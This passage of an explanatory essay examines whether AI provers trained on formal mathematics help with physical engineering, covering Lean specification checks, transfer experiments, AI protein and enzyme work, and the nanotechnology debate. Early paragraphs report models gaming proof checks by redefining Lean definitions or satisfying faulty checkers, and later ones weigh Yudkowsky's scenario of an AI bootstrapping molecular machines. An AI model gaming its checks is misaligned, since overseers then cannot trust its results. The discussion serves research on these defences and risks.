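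Statements can also change in the middle of a long project. In *LeanMarathon*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how an AI that fixes one definition can silently alter a theorem that depends on it. They consider a valid proof of the wrong theorem the failure that wastes the most work, since everything built on it is lost. In their system, one agent only compares the researchers' intended theorem with its written and formal versions. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything. The system formalised all seven target theorems from two research papers, proving 258 lemmas and theorems on the way, but people supplied the targets.

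Some errors come from models that exploit the test. Arnal and colleagues found they needed strict checks because models can make a problem trivial by using special features of Lean to redefine important mathematical objects. Their test runs every proof through comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for high-stakes cases, so that a model can't change the statement or its definitions. A model that exploits a weaker test is doing much the same thing as the model that learned to write "python" to satisfy a faulty checker.

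The danger is greatest when one system writes both the statement and the proof, and training rewards it whenever the kernel accepts the proof. The system then gets the same reward for an easy statement that doesn't express the intended claim as for a hard one that does. Statements with contradictory hypotheses are the easiest to prove, because every conclusion follows from a contradiction.

Ngo's solver is less exposed to these problems. Many of the statements AlphaProof trained on were bad translations, but they were still mathematical statements, and finding valid proofs of them was still practice. A prover could therefore become superhuman even if many of its exercises misstated their sources. Its designers would have to stop it from changing definitions, and the checks in AutoformBench show how to do this. The specification gap matters more when people want to use what the prover produces.

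### From a theorem to a physical device

Formal checking leaves people with much less to judge, because they can concentrate on the statement. For example, in Tau Ceti, a Lean library, people control the roadmap, which sets out what the library should contain, and review any changes to the roadmap. AI systems write and review the code. In the Yang–Mills case, the committee declared itself satisfied 15 days after OpenAI's announcement, far too soon for five people to have understood a million lines.

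People can also use the kernel to test a statement, by asking a prover to derive simple facts that should follow from it or to find an example that meets all its hypotheses. The faulty twin-prime theorem would fail such a test. Its proof never uses the fact that p and p + 2 are supposed to be prime, so the same three lines would "prove" that there are infinitely many even primes. Two mathematicians could also formalise a conjecture separately and have a prover check that their versions are equivalent. These checks give exact answers, but someone has to think of the right tests, and two mathematicians can share a misunderstanding.

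Specifying a physical device is a much larger task. Suppose someone wants an AI to design a water pump. The flow rate and pressure are easy to write down, but a full specification would also have to cover grit in the water, drops in voltage, how long the seals must last, how much leakage is acceptable, and what happens when a technician fits a part backwards. If the list leaves something out, a design can meet every written requirement and still fail in use. A mathematician can trace every term in a Lean statement back through its definitions to the basic notions of Lean's logic, but "grit" and "technician" refer to things in the world, and no chain of definitions captures everything about them that might affect a pump.

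Engineers could still use proofs for part of the work. In *Axioms for physical reasoning*, Douglas (2026) points out that most results in theoretical physics aren't theorems, because physicists trust arguments that nobody has made rigorous. He writes such reasoning down as axioms so that Lean can check what follows from them. Engineers could do the same with the laws of fluid flow and the strength of steel, and the kernel could then confirm that a pump's design meets its specification. The proof would be exact but would depend on axioms about steel and water that only measurements can support.

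People would also still have to write the specification. An AI could fill in missing requirements by working out what the pump's owners would want, but that would take a good deal of knowledge about people, which a prover trained only on formal mathematics lacks.

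## Whether ability trained on checkable problems carries over to physical engineering

A kernel can check a pump's design only against axioms and a specification that people supply. An AI that became very good at checkable problems might still do the rest of the engineering well, if what it learned also works where no exact check exists. Yudkowsky expected abilities to carry over, while sceptics about engineering expect much less carryover. Controlled experiments on small language models test part of this question, and AI work on proteins, materials and enzymes tests more of it with fewer controls.

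### Training on mathematics and testing on other tasks

The simplest experiment is to train a language model on mathematics alone and measure how its scores on other tasks change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning and based the reward only on whether the final answer was right. The model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions, it rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. A second copy, trained to imitate a larger model's written solutions to the same problems, fell to 21.1% on the tests that need little reasoning.

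The model, which had practised only mathematics, also improved on four other reasoning tests, covering science, programming, planning and medicine. Its average score on them rose from 30.2% to about 51%. (The paper gives 60.0%, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.) More than half of that gain comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the average still rises from 36.6% to 46.2%.

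However, the result depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Someone who tested only Qwen could easily have concluded that mathematical training helps in general.

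In both studies, most of the other tests have answer keys, so they provide little evidence about tasks where nobody can grade an answer exactly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) included two tests of open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, with its answers graded by a rule-based checker. Another was trained on chat prompts, with its answers graded by a *reward model*, a separate network that has learned which answers people prefer.

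| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 43.4% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 43.4% | 29.9% |
| Chat, with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation considerably, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable problems still didn't close the gap, scoring 30.3%. Another language model judged the conversations, so the scores may partly reflect that model's biases.

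The bottom row is more surprising, because a model that practised only chat gained almost as much in mathematics as the model that practised mathematics. Yin and colleagues also found that the gains on checkable tests were mostly in place after 1,000 prompts, which seems too few to teach a model much mathematics. Much of the improvement probably came from bringing out abilities the base model already had. If so, these experiments are weaker evidence about whether mathematical skill carries over than their headline numbers suggest, since a narrow prover would have no such abilities to bring out.

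### Why practice can help one task and harm another

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They treat each answer as the outcome of two choices, first a strategy and then the details. Training on one kind of problem makes the strategies that work there more likely, and the change spreads to other problems to the extent that the model represents them as similar. With only two strategies and one training problem, their result reduces to

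new odds = old odds × (change in the odds during training)^c

where c measures how much the new problem resembles the training problem.

Suppose that before training on mathematics, a model facing a faulty pump is equally likely to derive the cause from theory or ask for a measurement. On mathematics problems, training raises the odds of deriving rather than measuring from 1:1 to 9:1, because measuring never proves a theorem. If the pump looks nothing like mathematics to the model (c = 0), it still asks for a measurement half the time. If c is 0.5, the odds of deriving become 3:1, and it asks a quarter of the time. If c is 1, it asks one time in ten. In the last two cases, training has made the model worse at diagnosing faults that only a measurement can reveal.

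The same mechanism can also help, because splitting a problem into parts works for both theorems and pumps, and practising it on one should encourage its use on the other. The mathematics behind this rests on simplifying assumptions, including that the training problems are unrelated, but it explains how one training method can have opposite effects on two models.

The same paper also reports that after training on mathematics, models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer in 1,024 attempts, because they had concentrated on fewer strategies. Someone who can check every attempt for free may lose from this, while an engineer who can build only one prototype gains. An exception was a puzzle called BoxNet, on which Qwen improved both at the first attempt (3.8% to 9.9%) and over 1,024 attempts (34% to 51%).

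No model in these studies had to design anything physical, and the models were far smaller than the ones that solved open problems in 2026. The studies make it plausible that training on checkable problems improves an AI's reasoning about engineering on paper, but they don't measure whether it reduces the number of prototypes an engineer has to build.

### Protein structures and protein designs

AI's best-known success with physical matter is predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for decades to work out the shape from the sequence. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely did so in a blind contest, whose organisers held back structures that laboratories had only just measured. Its median score was about 92 out of 100. AlphaFold doesn't plan experiments. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’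 CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes its strength to specialised data that scientists had collected over decades. Those data let AlphaFold save biologists many new experiments, but most engineering problems have no comparable archive.

Designing a new protein is harder, because nobody has measured the answer in advance. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design *minibinders*, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Many drugs work this way, so designing minibinders is an early step in drug development. Two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed minibinders for 15 targets. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

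Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic calculated from a public database that 10% to 15% is typical, but the comparison is rough because the database covers other targets and methods. A contest on one of the same targets, a protein called RBX1, allows a closer comparison. On that target, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it concentrated on a single target at a time, compared with 3.7% of the entries from human participants.

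These success rates are far higher than the one-in-a-million odds in the earlier example. When 27% of designs work, a laboratory needs to test only about four on average to find a good one. But failures tend to cluster by target. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to bind. If each design had an independent 27% chance of working, 90 failures in a row would be practically impossible. The models failed to capture something about that target, so making more designs of the same kind would not have helped.

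The models planned the computing, chose where on each target to bind, ran design programs that the field already uses, improved the results over several cycles and picked which candidates to submit. Anthropic gave them a detailed prompt of about 30,000 tokens, 24 or 48 hours per session and thousands of hours on high-end chips, but no further scientific guidance. People ordered the proteins, and the reported campaign had only one round of laboratory tests, so it doesn't show whether the models could learn from a failed design and plan a better experiment.

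In the same report's second case, Claude Opus 5 did propose an experiment, though a routine one. Anthropic gave it raw measurements of a chemical compound, and it reported a purity of 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. The experiment it proposed was adding heavy water to the sample to identify certain hydrogen atoms. The laboratory had already run that check, and Opus 5 correctly interpreted the data after catching a mistake in its first reading.

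### A laboratory that revised its own recipes

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, plans and runs experiments within a fixed set of procedures. In 2023 its team reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, all of which calculations had predicted would be stable. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software analyzed X-ray patterns to infer what they had made. When a recipe failed, the software chose another based on earlier results.

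Outside chemists then examined the X-ray data and disputed most of the identifications. They argued that A-Lab had found no new materials, since it had misidentified many of its products and the others were already known. The robots had worked quickly, but the check on their products was imperfect. If a laboratory mistakes a mixture of known compounds for a new one, it will also choose its next recipe based on a false result.

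### The enzyme claim of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had discovered a new enzyme system with repeats like those in CRISPR. According to *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a natural defence system of bacteria that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, so a similar pattern elsewhere is a promising lead.

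About 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a database for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, the search narrowed more than 200,000 possible genes for such enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to about 20. An agent noticed short pieces of DNA repeating at regular intervals beside one of these genes, in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic calls the system ART.

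The laboratory evidence so far shows only that the repeats produce small RNA molecules. Anthropic's scientists saw many of these RNAs during infection in data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers, and found small RNAs again when they put the repeats into the bacterium *E. coli*. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses those RNAs or that the system can edit genes, and nobody knows yet what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that human scientists carried out all the experiments and that the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

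Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding was essentially the same as his own unpublished one. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN, whose report Scripps News carried, that he had given his private Claude account drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He did not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He suggested that either information about it had reached the model through training or, more plausibly in his view, people had given the search more prior knowledge and direction than "autonomous discovery" implies.

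Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. If Mestre is right about either possibility, the case is weaker evidence of what Claude can find unaided, though the repeats and their RNAs would still be real. A team at Stanford had also independently described a comparable but distinct system, so discoveries of this kind were already possible in this area.

Even by Anthropic's account, the agents did only the part of the work that resembles mathematics. A program can check whether a DNA sequence repeats as quickly as it can check a proof, but finding out what the repeats are for takes experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

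| System | What it computed | Laboratory evidence | Did it plan experiments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | The shapes of proteins | Agreed closely with structures that laboratories had measured | No |
| A-Lab | Recipes for 58 compounds | Its team claimed 41 successes, which outside chemists dispute | Yes, within fixed procedures |
| Claude, protein design | 1,320 designs | 354 bound to their targets | It planned the computing and chose designs for one round of tests |
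| Claude, enzyme search | About 20 leads from over 200,000 genes | The repeats in one lead produce short RNAs, with no known function | It chose leads, and people ran the experiments |

The results in the table are mixed. General-purpose models can already greatly reduce the number of physical trials where good data and good simulations exist, but the one system that both planned and judged its own experiments had trouble judging them.

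### What the 2026 proofs change for engineers and physicists

A superhuman prover could also help engineers directly if its theorems removed obstacles in their work. The two most famous results of 2026 concern equations that engineers and physicists use all the time, but the results have changed little in practice.

Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft and forecasters use them to predict the weather. The new proof shows that a suitable force can make an idealised fluid develop a singularity. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, says this doesn't affect the settings in which people use the equations, and that mathematicians and engineers have found ways to cope with how hard they are to solve. An aircraft designer computes an approximate flow and compares it with wind-tunnel measurements. She needs to know how large the error is for her wing,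 which she can't learn from a proof that some specially constructed flow breaks down.

The Yang–Mills result has a similar relation to physics. Physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well, and Edward Witten doesn't expect the existence proof to change how they work. Tadeusz Balaban had laid out a very complicated but workable programme for the proof in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that with ten people like Balaban, it "would have been done by the 1990s".

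A proof of the mass gap could matter more, since it might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons, but Witten knows of no comparable earlier work that an AI could build on. His remarks suggest that the AI's advantage in this case was its ability to carry out a long, known plan. That ability would also be useful in engineering, where many calculations are too laborious to attempt, though it would help less with a machine that nobody has a workable plan for.

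### Drexler's design case and Smalley's objections

Molecular nanotechnology is the hardest case, and the one this debate started from. Drexler set out the technical argument for it in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift and react where they happen to meet. Drexler proposed machines that hold a reactive molecule on a stiff arm and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. He called this *mechanosynthesis*. The parts would be "diamondoid", made of strong carbon frameworks like those in diamond. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that promotes the idea, describes a desktop factory that would use simple fuels such as natural gas or propane, along with electricity and cooling, to make large products with every atom in place.

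An obvious worry is that heat makes atoms jiggle, so an arm can't hold them still. Drexler's case relies on calculating how much. The typical displacement of an arm's tip in one direction is

σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k_s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a bond in diamond. Suppose a molecule lands in the wrong place if the tip is more than 0.1 nanometres off. This will happen about once in a million times. With an arm a tenth as stiff, it will happen about once in eight. The design is therefore possible in principle as far as heat is concerned, but only with very stiff parts.

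A billion carbon atoms make a cube of diamond less than a fifth of a micrometre across. Placing them one at a time, with one error in a million, would leave about a thousand mistakes. A real design would need ways to detect errors or to work despite them.

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, rejected the idea in 2001. His "fat fingers" objection was that a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved. Controlling all of them would take many manipulators, and these are made of atoms too, so they wouldn't fit. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom would bond to the manipulator and stay stuck to it.

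Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, already build molecules by bringing the right parts together, without gripping every atom. Smalley answered in a published 2003 exchange that enzymes need water, which restricts what they can make, and that no enzyme makes diamond or steel. Drexler said his machines would not depend on water because they would position the parts mechanically. *Grey goo is unlikely* mentions that some people think Smalley made up an unworkable approach and argued against that.

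Both men were partly right. Living cells prove that molecular machines can build complicated things from instructions, so no general law of chemistry forbids it, but they prove this only for soft materials in water. The sticky-fingers objection is too strong as a general rule. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of an atomic force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and to put one back into a gap. This showed that a mechanical tip can release an atom, but not that a machine could do so a billion times on diamond.

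*Grey goo is unlikely* raises other physical difficulties for self-replicating machines meant to outdo living cells. Large temperature differences can't persist at very small scales, so a machine of that size can't melt material the way a 3D printer does. A machine that needs rare elements will have trouble finding them outdoors, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria. Yudkowsky's version would avoid the second problem because it would build itself from the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. These objections rule out particular designs and make the remaining ones harder, but they don't show that no design can work.

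### How far the experiments had got

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) is the most useful review of progress for this debate. Its pseudonymous writer, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, said he wasn't an expert on mechanosynthesis and consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about the experiments. He described a field with many calculations and very little laboratory success on diamond, and he doubted that an AI could quickly turn it into working machines. He later stressed that he had examined one proposed route to disaster and had not claimed to refute concerns about AI in general.

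The review is better evidence of how far people had got than of how far an AI could get. Few people had worked on building diamond this way, so slow progress may partly reflect a lack of money and interest. Still, there is no known experimental trend that a faster researcher would only have to extend.

None of the AI results described above involved diamond mechanosynthesis. By late 2026, the relevant advances had come from neighbouring fields. Claude's protein binders are more relevant than they may seem, because Yudkowsky's scenario begins with proteins rather than diamond. He imagined an AI emailing DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then getting a person to mix the products. The proteins would assemble into a crude first factory, which would build the stronger machinery.

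AI can now do a small part of the first step. When it designs a protein to bind to a chosen target, it succeeds about a quarter of the time. The parts of a protein factory would also need to move, carry reactive molecules, release them at the right moment and assemble with dozens of other parts. Of all these requirements, binding probably has the best data behind it.

### Which parts can be proved, simulated or only tested

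The design of a molecular factory breaks up into tasks that need different kinds of evidence:

| Kind of evidence | Parts of the task | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | That the control program does what its specification requires, that moving parts never collide in the planned geometry, and that error correction copes with a stated error rate | The specification or the stated error rate |
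| Simulation with a known error | How stiff a part is, how much heat shakes it, and how much energy a single reaction needs | Small errors that grow, and reactions nobody thought to simulate |
| Experiment | How to make the first tools, how clean the surfaces stay, which unwanted reactions occur, and how parts wear | Anything the test conditions don't cover |

A superhuman prover would help most with the top row. It might also help with the middle row by proving bounds on a simulation's error, but those bounds have to be very tight. For example, the rate of a chemical reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. Faster quantum chemistry methods commonly get this barrier wrong by about 0.1 electronvolts, which changes the predicted rate at room temperature by a factor of about 50. If two reactions compete, such an error can make the unwanted one look negligible when it actually dominates.

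Better methods have smaller errors, and an AI could find better methods still. The laws of quantum mechanics that govern these reactions are well known, so reducing the errors is mainly a problem of computation. The bottom row requires observation, because nobody can calculate how a contaminated tip behaves without knowing what is on it.

### How few experiments might be enough

Yudkowsky thinks a mind much smarter than humans could learn from far less evidence than people need. In principle, each bit of evidence can rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so a few well-chosen observations might rule out most of them. He also notes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, but have voiced that doubt less often since AlphaFold 2.

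AlphaFold supports him on one point, because it showed that a problem that had seemed to need an impossible amount of computing was manageable. But AlphaFold relied on the results of decades of laboratory work, so it is poor evidence that an AI could succeed without them. An AI working on mechanosynthesis would have far fewer relevant measurements to start from.

The argument about bits also has a limit that greater intelligence can't remove. Halving the possibilities works only if the AI is already considering the right answer and an affordable experiment can distinguish between the possibilities. A microscope image contains millions of bits, but may contain none about a reaction that happens later, somewhere else.

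More importantly, engineers run experiments to build things as well as to learn, because they have to build one tool before they can use it to build the next. The binder campaign allows a rough estimate of how long this could take. Suppose a route to a molecular factory has ten stages, each stage needs a new molecular part, and a round of tests takes a month. If the AI submits 30 designs per stage and does as well as it did with binders, it has a 14 in 15 chance of finding a working part in each round. Its chance of completing all ten stages in ten months, with no repeated rounds, is then (14/15)^10, or about one half.

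This example understates the difficulty of building a factory, because the parts are much harder to design than binders. But an AI that failed at one stage could also look for a way around it, which the example doesn't allow for. The example suggests that the number of rounds depends more on the number of stages than on the number of candidates. A smarter designer would fail less often and might find a shorter route, but it would still have to wait for each stage to finish.

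Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI could learn nanotechnology by trial and error, because a million failed attempts would cost too much. He argues that an AI that succeeded would have to carry over abilities it had learned elsewhere. His position therefore depends on transfer even more than the sceptics' does. The transfer studies found real but uneven effects in small models. The models that design proteins well were trained on the biological literature and use programs built on biological data. So far, ability in physical design has come with knowledge of the physical domain, and no experiment has separated the two.

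Molecular nanotechnology therefore falls towards the experimental end of the range from proof to experiment, at least until someone has working first-generation tools. After that it should move towards simulation, because engineers could measure how the tools behave and correct their models. We can be fairly confident that an AI would need some laboratory work, because nobody has the measurements it would start from, but much less confident about how much. The evidence is consistent with a few dozen well-chosen rounds of experiments, with many years of work, and with the possibility that diamondoid machines of the kind Drexler described will never work well enough to be worth building.
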